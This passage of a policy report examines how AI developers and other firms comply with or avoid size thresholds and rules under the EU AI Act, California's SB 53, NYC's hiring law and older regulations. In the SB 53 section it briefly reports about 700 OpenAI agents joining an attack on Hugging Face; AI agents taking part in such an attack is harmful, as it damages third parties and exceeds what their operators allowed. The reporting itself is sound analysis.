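Of these, 1,129 made a statement about compliance or responsibility (the paper's conclusion gives 1,128). Only nine claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. Most of the others described tools for checking compliance or reference material about the Act.

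The statements were usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners wrote that their model complied, while others wrote that users in the EU were responsible for obeying the Act, or pointed to the developer of the model they had started from. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the statements deal more with who is responsible than with how to comply. A software company that wants to build a hiring tool on such a model learns that it is responsible for obeying the law, but not what data the model was trained on or how it performed in tests.

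Some of these statements also have less legal effect than providers may expect. A provider cannot transfer its own duties to users by assigning them on a card, but under Article 25 a customer who ignores a clear ban on high-risk uses can become responsible for those duties.

Nine claims are too few to generalise from, but one shows how a publisher can misread the Act's scope. The model's owner wrote that it was not a general-purpose model because the Act's threshold was 10^23 operations. That figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and the Act's definition has no compute threshold. The owner may still have been right about the model, since few models trained with less compute can do a wide range of tasks. That would remove the duties for general-purpose models, but not those for systems built on the model.

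At least one owner withdrew models partly because of the Act. The owner of the repository for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, older image generators from Stability AI, announced in a discussion thread that it had "officially deprecated" both to tidy up its range of models and "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. It is hard to tell how much the Act mattered, since the owner gave both reasons together. If these models count as general-purpose, the owner acted well before the August 2027 deadline for older models of that kind.

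Other users did little to check owners' compliance. Fifteen threads alleged a violation, but one person started ten of them, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three of those. Four of the remaining five were about missing licences or copyright.

More than 99.9% of cards did not mention the Act, but that does not show that their publishers were relying on an exemption. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers rely on the open-source exemption, but they have no direct evidence of it. A publisher may also have never heard of the Act, have no duties under it, or have posted the required copyright policy and training summary without naming the Act. The search also missed private repositories and cards in other languages. The study therefore cannot measure how often publishers comply with the Act.

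### How many models could meet the open-source conditions

A publisher that wants the open-source exemption must release its model under a suitable licence and publish enough information for others to use it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise earlier audits, which suggest that many publishers do neither.

Stalnaker and colleagues found that only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in a form that software can read. If that share still holds, about 1.1 million of the 3 million models in the 2026 collection have one. The number with a licence may be higher, because some owners state the terms only in the text of the model card. Not all of these licences qualify, however. One that bans commercial use, for example, does not. A model with no licence cannot qualify, even if its owner meant to share it freely.

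Documentation is also often incomplete. In 2024 Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards and found that fewer than half of the models on the site had one. Owners who wrote a card rarely filled in the limitations section, although the Commission expects publishers of exempt models to explain what a model cannot do. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that two-thirds of models had a card by September 2026, but they checked only that the file existed, and a card can be nearly empty.

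The datasets used to train models are also often poorly documented. Longpre and colleagues found that more than 70% of the datasets they audited on two hosting sites lacked a licence. Kapitsaki examined 11,682 popular dataset cards and found that only about 400 (3.47%) described where the data came from. These gaps make it harder to carry out the two duties that the exemption leaves in place, because a developer that trains on a dataset of unknown origin will struggle to summarise its training content or show that it respected copyright.

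None of these audits counts the models that meet all the conditions at once. Multiplying the percentages would probably give too low a figure, because owners who choose a licence are also more likely to write a proper model card. The exemption matters little for most of the 3 million models. Many are small, specialised or lightly modified versions of other people's models, and their publishers have no general-purpose duties to be exempted from.

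The share of widely used general-purpose models that qualify would be a more useful figure, and it is probably higher than these averages suggest. Another of the audits, by Yang and colleagues, found documentation for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets but only 7.9% of those with no downloads. Some failures would also be easy to correct, since an owner who holds the rights can add a licence in minutes.

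### Employers who judge their own coverage

New York City's law on hiring software, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, has applied since July 2023, so there is a longer record of how employers behave under it than under SB 53 or the EU's high-risk rules. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75.

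Coverage depends on how much the employer relies on the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool in three situations:

- the employer relies on its output alone;
- the employer gives its output more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses its output to overrule a human judgement.

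An employer that gives a ranking score and an interview equal weight can therefore conclude that it is not covered, but if it gives the score slightly more weight, it needs an audit. Employers make this judgement themselves, and outsiders can rarely see how a recruiter weighs a score. An employer that decides it is not covered has no audit to commission, summary to post or notice to send. The law does not pass these duties to the vendor, so the applicant can rely only on general anti-discrimination law.

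Groves and colleagues counted nineteen audits in the law's first six months (*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 2024). That is very few for a city the size of New York, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knew how many employers were using covered tools. Some employers may have ignored the law, while others may have correctly decided that it did not apply to them.

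A later audit suggests that the city could not tell these employers apart. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's summary, the department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. That does not mean that 17 companies broke the law, since one company may have had several problems.

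The department also relied on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Better call handling would help, but complaints would still be a poor way to enforce a law when employers judge for themselves whether it covers them. An applicant who receives no notice may not know that software ranked them, and so has no reason to complain.

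Reviewing published audits has a similar weakness, because it mostly checks employers that already accept that the law covers them. The department has since agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which could reveal whether employers that claim to give a score little weight really do. The EU's rules at least require vendors to register systems they consider exempt, but New York City's law has no similar requirement for employers that decide it doesn't cover them.

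### Safety frameworks under SB 53

Many leading AI developers had published safety frameworks before California's SB 53 required them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces the frameworks of twelve developers that published one after a 2024 international summit in Seoul, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies SB 53 would cover were "basically already doing these things". The existence of their frameworks is therefore weak evidence that the law changed much.

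SB 53 does not necessarily cover all twelve companies, which include Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. A small developer that voluntarily publishes a framework gains less from SB 53's revenue threshold, because it has already written one. It still gains something, because the act requires only large frontier developers to follow their frameworks.

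Even a large developer can reduce its duties by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days. Zhu compared successive versions of frameworks commitment by commitment and found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The table covers the main revisions from 2026, including new commitments. A change counts as unclear if readers could not learn from the developer's own account that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

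| Developer | Changes to commitments | Changes left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 86 | 58 |
| Meta | 81 | 54 |
| xAI | 44 | No account found |
| Google DeepMind | 27 | 13 |
| Naver | 24 | 17 |
| Microsoft | 21 | 18 |

Some developers weakened their commitments openly. Meta's list of changes records that it replaced a rule against releasing high-risk models with one that allows release once it has reduced the risk.

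xAI's revision of June 2026 raises a clearer question of compliance. The company had promised to keep a model's rate of dishonest answers on a standard test below one in two. It replaced this limit with a general promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable, and Zhu found no changelog, post or other explanation. If xAI is a large frontier developer and the revision was material, SB 53 required it to publish a justification. The act does not define a "material modification", so xAI could argue that it owed none.

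Anthropic's figures are for its long-standing voluntary policy. The company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, first issued on 19 December 2025, part of which follows SB 53 almost word for word. Weakening the voluntary policy may therefore have left Anthropic's legal duties unchanged. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions of the framework, so readers cannot check how it has changed. The company publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to the voluntary policy, but not of the large one in the table.

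Revisions did not become clearer after SB 53 took effect. Developers left 60% of changes unclear in three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later revisions for which the table gives a count. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect. Zhu also used language models for much of the classification, and no one else independently checked it.

A developer can also narrow its framework by interpreting it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI denied breaking SB 53, arguing that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that this one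 could not. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that ability.

Both sides accepted that SB 53 applied to OpenAI, but an ambiguous sentence in a framework can spare a developer as much work as an explicit exemption.

### A break-in below the reporting threshold

Another dispute is over which incidents SB 53 covers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in summer 2026. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

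California's law did not require a report, so the public had to rely on what OpenAI chose to disclose and on outside investigators working on terms the company had agreed to. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Senator Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The bill would at least have required annual audits, whether or not the company consented.

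At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan complained that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can read the frameworks and the release reports, so they would easily notice a missing framework. But the summaries of risk from internal use are confidential, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes, so only the state could see that one was missing or careless.

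California is still pursuing the case by other means. The attorney general opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August the company asked the state to add rules to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

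The companies in these disputes are far above SB 53's revenue threshold, so their conduct is weak evidence of how a smaller frontier developer would behave with lighter duties. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that one choice California faces in implementing the law is which companies to cover.

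## How firms in other industries responded to size thresholds

The revenue tests in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are too new for anyone to study how AI companies adjust their growth in response. Labour, securities, merger and banking laws have used size thresholds for much longer. Companies clearly respond to some of these thresholds, but it is often hard to tell whether a company stayed small or only made itself look small.

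### How bunching reveals avoidance

If a costly duty starts at 50 employees, some firms that would have had 50 or 51 will stop at 49. Economists call the resulting cluster bunching. To measure it, they count the firms of each size and draw a smooth curve through the numbers well away from the threshold. The curve gives an estimate of how many firms there would have been near the threshold without the law. The figures in this example are invented:

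| Employees | Firms expected from the curve | Firms observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 104 | 110 | +6 |
| 49 | 102 | 150 | +48 |
| 50 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 51 | 98 | 86 | −12 |
| 52 | 96 | 94 | −2 |

There are 54 more firms than expected below the threshold and 54 fewer above it, which suggests that about 54 firms changed their size, or their reported size, because of the law. Researchers can check these expected numbers against data from before the law began or from a country without it.

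*The Costs of Firm Growth* points out that a larger cluster indicates a heavier burden only if the cost of adjusting the measured quantity stays the same. Even a minor duty could produce a large cluster at 49 employees, because postponing one hire costs a firm little, but few firms would accept the expense of turning away a fifth of their customers to escape the same duty.

Four different responses can produce a similar cluster:

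| Response | What changes | What a researcher needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Staying small | The firm hires, invests or sells less | Reliable data on the firm's real activity |
| Misreporting size | Only the reported number | A second, independent record of the same number |
| Splitting up | One business becomes several companies | Ownership records that link the companies |
| Changing the timing or form of a deal | The date, price or structure of a transaction | Data on deals, or on conduct around the measuring date |

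The distinction matters to a legislature because the economy loses some growth when firms stay small, whereas firms that misreport their size may grow as before but deprive people of the protection the law should give them.

### French firms with 49 employees

For many years, French firms that reached 50 employees had to share profits with their workers and set up a health and safety committee and a works council, which represents staff in dealings with management. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied the effect of these rules using tax records from 1995 to 2007 covering about 200,000 manufacturing firms.

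In France, firms clustered just below 50 employees, and the number of firms fell sharply between 49 and 50. The United States had no similar cluster. French firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size, with about 12% having the same number of employees a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of those with 52.

Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost larger firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The figure ranged from 0.7% to 5.9% depending on how quickly they assumed firms lose efficiency as they grow. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, mainly because French wages do not fall easily, so the rules cause unemployment. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3% of GDP. Nearly all of that is the cost of compliance, which they count as waste, and only 0.02% of GDP is output lost because workers end up in the wrong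 firms.

These estimates depend on employers reporting their size honestly. Garicano and colleagues thought most did, because France had more than 2,000 inspectors and employers who lied could face heavy fines.

*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) checked this by recalculating each firm's size from social security records, in which employers declare every worker individually. The spike at 49 employees disappeared. At every size, many firms made small errors in their tax returns, but the share declaring too few workers rose from about 50% to 70% near the threshold. Some firms with more than 70 employees still declared 49.

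Firms that under-reported their employee count often escaped the rules. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% at a declared size of 50 employees, but did not jump at a real size of 50. The tax office generally had no use for the count, so firms faced no real penalty for a false figure. But the count was also public, and unions and workers had little other information about a firm's size because they could not see the payroll data. In practice, whether anyone asked for a works council therefore depended on the number the employer declared.

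Even workers who challenged an employer could wait a long time. In one case about profit-sharing for 2005, the works council's auditor counted 50.31 employees in one month, while the employer's auditor counted 49.98. France's highest civil court accepted the works council's figures in 2017.

The two studies disagree about how much the rules hold firms back. Garicano and colleagues also tried social security data and got similar cost estimates, although the drop at 50 was less clear. Askenazy and colleagues are more convincing about the spike, because under-reporting rises exactly where it helps the employer and the presence of works councils tracks the declared headcount. They also found that firms declaring 49 employees grew about as much as those declaring 50. This does not prove that the rules had no effect on growth, because firms that under-reported had already been growing much faster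 than those that didn't.

Bunching is less common in other countries than the French tax data might suggest. Garicano and colleagues cite studies of Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India which found that firms grew more slowly just below a threshold, but that the thresholds had little effect on the overall spread of firm sizes. The possible reasons they give include patchy enforcement and errors in the employment data.

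### Splitting one business into several companies

Most of the French rules applied to each company separately, so a business that wanted 60 workers could have set up two companies with 30 each. Company records would then have shown two small firms instead of one business with 60 workers.

Garicano and colleagues looked for signs of this. They found the same drop at 50 employees among companies that did not belong to any group, so splitting cannot explain the whole pattern. The drop was smaller when they added related companies together than when they counted each company separately, as one would expect if some groups had divided their workforce to stay under the threshold. This is only weak evidence, because a group may own several companies for other reasons, such as having bought one.

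They also looked for an unusual number of new companies starting with 45 to 49 employees, but did not find one. This is a weak test, because a business that split in half would more likely create companies with 25 or 30 employees.

The French evidence on whether companies split to stay below the threshold is indirect. Neither a spike in the number of companies with 49 employees nor a comparison of company and group totals can show a split taking place. To show one, a researcher would have to follow the same owners and workers from one company into several and establish that the division happened as the business approached the threshold.

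### American companies below $75 million

The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires managers to assess the controls that keep their company's accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to check that assessment. From 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed both duties for companies with a public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold) below $75 million. Managers of these companies eventually had to make the assessment, but Congress permanently exempted the companies from the auditor's check in 2010.

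Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared exempt companies with slightly larger ones before and after the postponement. The larger companies were a useful comparison because shrinking below $75 million would not have exempted them. Until December 2005, a company could leave the stricter group only if its revenue and float were both below $25 million for two years.

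Their sample had 6,946 observations, each covering one company for one year. After the postponement, they found these changes among exempt companies:

| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Chance of being below $75 million a year later | 8.5 percentage points higher |
| Change in investment, for exempt companies nearer the threshold | Lower by 3.3% of total assets |
| Shares held by outsiders, for exempt companies nearer the threshold | About 4% fewer |
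| Share of good and bad news that was bad, in the measuring quarter | 28.9 percentage points higher |
| Chance that earnings rose on the year before, in the measuring quarter | 5.4 percentage points lower |

Rows 1, 4 and 5 compare exempt companies with the larger ones, while rows 2 and 3 compare exempt companies near the threshold with smaller exempt companies. The news estimate is the least precise because it uses only 175 quarterly observations.

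The study can distinguish some of the responses that bunching alone cannot. Cutting investment keeps the business itself small, while reducing the number of shares that outsiders hold lowers the public float without necessarily changing the business. The news and earnings results suggest that companies timed news and profits around the last business day of their second quarter, when the law measured their float. A company could temporarily lower its share price by releasing bad news before that day. Earnings also rose more than usual in the next quarter, as one would expect if managers had only delayed some profit.

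*Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation* (Dharmapala, 2016) applied the bunching method to the same threshold, using about 161,000 annual observations from 1993 to 2015. It found no bunching before the act. From 2003, the number of observations with a float between $66 million and $75 million exceeded the expected 1,334 by 257, or about 19%.

Some of these companies stayed well below the line, at $69 million to $71 million, probably so that a sudden rise in the share price wouldn't push them over it. On average, companies near the threshold reduced their float by about $1.7 million. With some further assumptions, Dharmapala estimated that they were avoiding a net cost of $4 million to $6 million each over several years. That estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe what it costs a company to hold down its float. The bunching faded, with almost none after 2009.

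*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimates that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. The estimate is based on how companies bunch just below several size thresholds that trigger such rules. The costs did more to discourage private companies from listing than to drive listed companies to leave, but they explained only a small part of the long fall in the number of listed American companies.

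### Mergers that companies do not have to report

American companies planning a large merger must notify the competition authorities and wait before completing it. Smaller deals are exempt from notification, but the authorities can still challenge them under competition law if they hear about them. By then, the companies may already have combined their businesses.

In 2001, Congress sharply raised the deal size at which merger notification became compulsory. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Effectively all of that rise was a response to the reduced scrutiny. The companies did not have to shrink or misreport anything to become exempt, because the threshold had moved above their deals. The study therefore shows what companies did once they were exempt, which bunching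 studies usually cannot.

Other companies qualified for exemptions by changing the form of their deals rather than their own size. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) summarises research which found that companies manipulated deals to avoid having to notify regulators. Product prices and the share values of the buyers' competitors rose afterwards, and both increases suggest weaker competition.

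Exempting small mergers from reporting can do much more harm than it saves. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* describes research on American dialysis clinics, which found that exempt mergers almost completely escaped enforcement and that the quality of care fell. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have brought about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. Patients need a clinic close to home, so even a small merger could remove the only local competitor.

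### Banks approaching an asset threshold

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and stricter ones at higher thresholds. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below a threshold increased their assets and lending more slowly. Slower lending is a real reduction in activity, so this is good evidence that some banks stayed small deliberately.

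Other banks crossed the threshold in one step by buying another bank. Banks approaching $10 billion in assets were significantly more likely to make an acquisition, and they paid more for it, according to Wharton's *Bright Lines*. This makes sense if the new rules bring large fixed costs, because a bank with $14 billion in assets can bear them more easily than one with $10.1 billion. A threshold meant to spare small banks may therefore have encouraged some of them to merge.

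The evidence is weaker at the higher thresholds. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, reported anecdotes about banks staying just below $50 billion and $250 billion, but too few banks were near either threshold for it to find systematic evidence of avoidance.

A better test came in 2019, when regulators replaced the single $50 billion threshold for large banks with several higher ones and introduced the duties more gradually. A Cleveland Fed Economic Commentary covering 2016 to 2023 found that after the change, fewer banks bunched below $50 billion and more bunched below $100 billion and $250 billion. Because the bunching moved with the thresholds, the rules are a more likely explanation than some unrelated feature of banks of that size.

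### What small companies saved and investors lost

Besides encouraging avoidance, an exemption lets companies that qualify without changing anything do less of what the law requires. Studies of Sarbanes-Oxley have produced conflicting results on whether that matters.

*The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) provides the best evidence for the exemption. It compared small companies that had to comply with similar ones that could wait. Compliance made companies report their earnings more cautiously, but it also reduced the market value of small firms. Investors seem to have thought the extra checks were worth less than they cost.

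*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) found that companies exempt from the auditor's check saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them misreported the state of their controls, and one part of the resulting loss came to $719 million. *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance* found that the quality of financial reporting deteriorated among exempt companies but not among those that had to comply.

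These findings are partly compatible. A company's shareholders pay the audit fee immediately, while the loss from a hidden weakness may appear years later, after some of them have sold their shares. Iliev's result shows that investors expected the rule to cost small companies more than it was worth to them, but it does not show that the exemption was harmless.

In all these studies, most of the measured gains and losses fall on the company's own investors. AI safety rules mainly protect other people, so a fall in share price would be a poor guide to the rules' value.

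### What carries over to AI

Few AI companies are likely to stay small to avoid SB 53's upper tier, which applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer heading for $520 million would have to turn away at least $20 million of business to stay out of it. If a fifth of that would have been profit, the company would lose about $4 million, as well as customers who might not come back. That could easily exceed the cost of writing a safety framework, though not necessarily the cost of following one. Limiting sales would make even less sense for a company whose sales are doubling every year.

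A cheaper way to stay under the threshold is to delay revenue. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a developer that moves a large contract from December to January might keep its lighter duties for another year. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that some managers would consider this, but a whole year's revenue is much harder to shift than a share price on a single day.

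Revenue is also hard to hide, because investors and tax authorities have reason to check it. A French employer could understate its workforce because nobody with access to the real number was checking. An AI company could more easily dispute what counts as revenue than conceal its sales. Splitting into subsidiaries would not help it stay under the threshold either, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act include affiliates' revenue, whereas most of the French rules applied to each company separately.

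Training compute is easier to adjust, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. Stopping at 9.5 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.05 × 10^26 would keep the developer outside both state laws and probably make its model only slightly less capable. A laboratory that needed several times as much compute to match its competitors would have to accept a clearly weaker model to stay below the threshold. A cluster of models just below 10^26 would therefore suggest that some developers were avoiding the rules, but not that the rules were very burdensome.

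The merger studies raise a different concern about how companies behave when no regulator is watching. General law still applies to an exempt AI developer, as it does to an exempt merging company, but the authorities may learn of a problem too late. An exemption from SB 53 removes less protection than an exemption from merger review, because competition authorities can go to court to stop a merger they have reviewed, while SB 53 mostly gives the state documents to read.

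Researchers will not be able to settle these questions with a bunching test, because there are too few AI developers. Dharmapala had more than a thousand expected observations near the Sarbanes-Oxley threshold and found 19% more than that. If five AI developers were near the $500 million line, a 19% excess would be about one company, which could be there by chance.

Counting models instead of companies would provide more data, especially around the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations. But developers rarely publish their training compute, and an outside estimate that is off by 20% can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. For now, individual companies' decisions and the reasons they gave at the time are likely to be better evidence.

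## Evidence that AI companies restructure to avoid the rules

A company can also avoid a rule by signing a different kind of contract, setting up a subsidiary or describing its product in another way. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian classify such methods under the EU AI Act in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. They include a method only if it obeys the letter of the Act, works against its purpose and saves the company money. They sort the methods by what the company is trying to escape:

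- The whole Act. A company runs its AI system outside the EU and has an employee there read the output before sending a decision to a customer in France. It can then argue that a human decision entered the EU and the AI's output did not.
- Some of the Act's duties, through an exemption. A developer publishes an open model that is too expensive for almost anyone else to run. It gets the relief for open models, while other companies gain very little from the release.
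- The stricter duties, by moving to a lighter category. A developer uses a large model to train a smaller one that is nearly as capable but took less than 10^25 operations, so the EU does not presume that it poses systemic risk.

Some of these methods might fail in court. The Act's preamble, for example, extends the rules to foreign companies whose output is intended for use in the EU, partly to prevent circumvention. No court had interpreted the Act when Yew and colleagues wrote.

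Companies have a financial motive to avoid the EU AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. But in June 2025, when the Act was still new, the paper reported little documentation of companies avoiding it. Many of its examples come from other fields, such as Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

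### Grading the cases

An outsider needs evidence that a reorganisation happened, and that the company did it at least partly to escape a rule, before calling it avoidance. Timing alone is weak evidence of motive, because AI companies reorganise often and legislatures have adopted so many AI laws since 2024 that some reorganisations were bound to coincide with a new one.

| Case | Conduct | Avoiding a rule as a motive |
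|---|---|---|
| Meta withholds the Llama 4 licence from the EU | Documented | Possible |
| Nvidia licenses Groq's technology and hires its executives | Documented | Alleged |
| Chinese companies buy AI chips through foreign subsidiaries | Alleged | Alleged |
| A developer moves its training out of the EU | Possible | Possible |
| SpaceX absorbs xAI | Documented | Unlikely, because the deal adds to the revenue that counts |

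### Models kept out of the EU

Meta's public use policy for Llama 4 excludes people and companies based in the EU, but the reason is less clear. When Meta kept an earlier model out of the EU in 2024, it blamed unpredictable European regulation. Its main dispute with regulators at the time, however, was over training on Europeans' personal data, which falls under data protection law, so the AI Act may have had little to do with the decision. Similarly, the owner of the withdrawn Stable Diffusion models gave compliance as only one of two reasons for withdrawing them.

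Staying out of the EU does not fit the definition of avoidance very well either. The Act is meant to protect people in the EU, and a developer that offers them nothing exposes them to less risk. A problem arises when another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway. If the developer has clearly excluded that market, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the other company as the model's provider, which means it has to publish a summary of training content it has never seen.

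### A licence instead of a merger

The best-known dispute over how an AI deal was structured concerns competition law. In December 2025 the chip maker Nvidia announced a $17 billion deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. According to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. The Justice Department soon began investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. This account comes from two unnamed people who spoke to the *New York Times*, so the motive remains an allegation.

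Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains that a licence followed by some hiring looks like two ordinary business decisions, not a merger that the companies would have had to report. Antitrust law is mainly concerned with who controls a company, and a non-exclusive licence gives Nvidia no formal control over Groq. The Justice Department would have to show that the deal worked as a merger. If it succeeded, it could seek fines, though Stanciuc considers it unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal.

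Nvidia answered that the deal promoted innovation and rewarded entrepreneurs, which does not explain why it chose a licence. A possible innocent explanation is that Nvidia wanted Groq's technology and a few of its people without the rest of the business. Groq still exists and can license the same technology to others, although it may no longer be able to compete as it did before.

In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed a similar deal, in which Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its technology. The authority treated the deal as a merger and cleared it. Regulators can therefore review such arrangements if the law lets them consider a deal's effect and not only its legal form.

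Nvidia has also tried to buy a company outright. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a Justice Department inquiry into whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. The two deals suggest that Nvidia chooses a deal's structure based at least partly on what it wants to acquire, since a licence to Hugging Face's software would not have given it control of the website.

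Neither deal was a way around an AI safety law, but a licence-and-hire deal with a frontier laboratory could leave the laboratory with duties under SB 53 that the company hiring its researchers doesn't have. Suppose a large technology company licenses a laboratory's frontier model for its own products and hires most of the researchers. The laboratory must publish a transparency report because it has deployed the model. The technology company hasn't trained the model, so it doesn't become a frontier developer until it starts a large enough training run of its own.

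The laboratory is still a frontier developer, but it has few people left to notice or report an incident. If its revenue then falls to $500 million or less, it moves to the lower tier the following year. In New York, a large frontier developer must renew its ownership statement when its model changes owner. A non-exclusive licence does not transfer ownership, so the state might not learn of the deal from a renewed statement unless the deal materially changed something else in it.

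### Relocation and foreign subsidiaries

*Red Teaming AI Policy* raises the possibility that developers will train their models outside the EU. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law applies to training elsewhere. A developer might therefore be able to adopt a less demanding policy by moving its training to another country. If it offered the model in the EU, the Act's other duties for model providers would still apply. It would also be hard to tell whether the developer moved for legal reasons or for others, such as cheaper electricity.

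Moving from one American state to another would achieve even less. The New York State Senate applied the RAISE Act to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. In AGORA's text of SB 53, the definition of a frontier developer does not mention where the developer is based. A laboratory that moved from San Francisco to Texas but still served Californian customers would probably still have to comply with SB 53.

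Courts have also been sceptical of arguments based on where computers are located. Google argued that an Illinois biometric privacy law did not apply to it because it had processed people's photographs on remote servers. The judge refused to dismiss the case, mainly because Illinois residents had taken and uploaded the photographs in Illinois.

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips to cover foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. It wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through those subsidiaries. The decision does not prove that any particular company had set up a subsidiary for that purpose, since large Chinese technology companies also need foreign subsidiaries to serve foreign customers.

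Companies also have a much stronger incentive to work around an export ban than an AI safety law. A company without chips can't train a large model, whereas a company in SB 53's upper tier has to write a safety framework and follow it. Willingness to work around an export ban is therefore weak evidence that a developer would restructure to escape SB 53.

### xAI and SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, absorbed xAI in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. The merger makes it harder for xAI to qualify for the law's lower tier, because SB 53 adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, and SpaceX has billions of dollars in sales. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that the companies merged to avoid the rules.

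The deal may not have changed xAI's legal position. xAI already owned the social network X, whose advertising sales had probably put xAI's revenue above $500 million. SB 53 also treats two companies as affiliates if the same person controls both. If Musk controlled SpaceX and xAI before the deal, SpaceX's revenue already counted toward xAI's total. The merger mainly removes doubt about whether it counts.

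### When the law treats two companies as one

Ordinary company law treats a parent and its subsidiary as separate legal persons. An AI law that applied to each company separately would therefore be easy to avoid, as some of the French employment rules may have been. Frontier AI laws and bills deal with this in different ways.

For the revenue test in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, an affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same person or company, whether directly or through intermediate companies. Counting an affiliate's revenue does not make the affiliate a frontier developer.

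SB 1047 needed no revenue rule because it had no revenue test. It dealt instead with companies that might use their structure to avoid paying. The California Legislature told courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, as far as the law allowed, if two conditions were both true:

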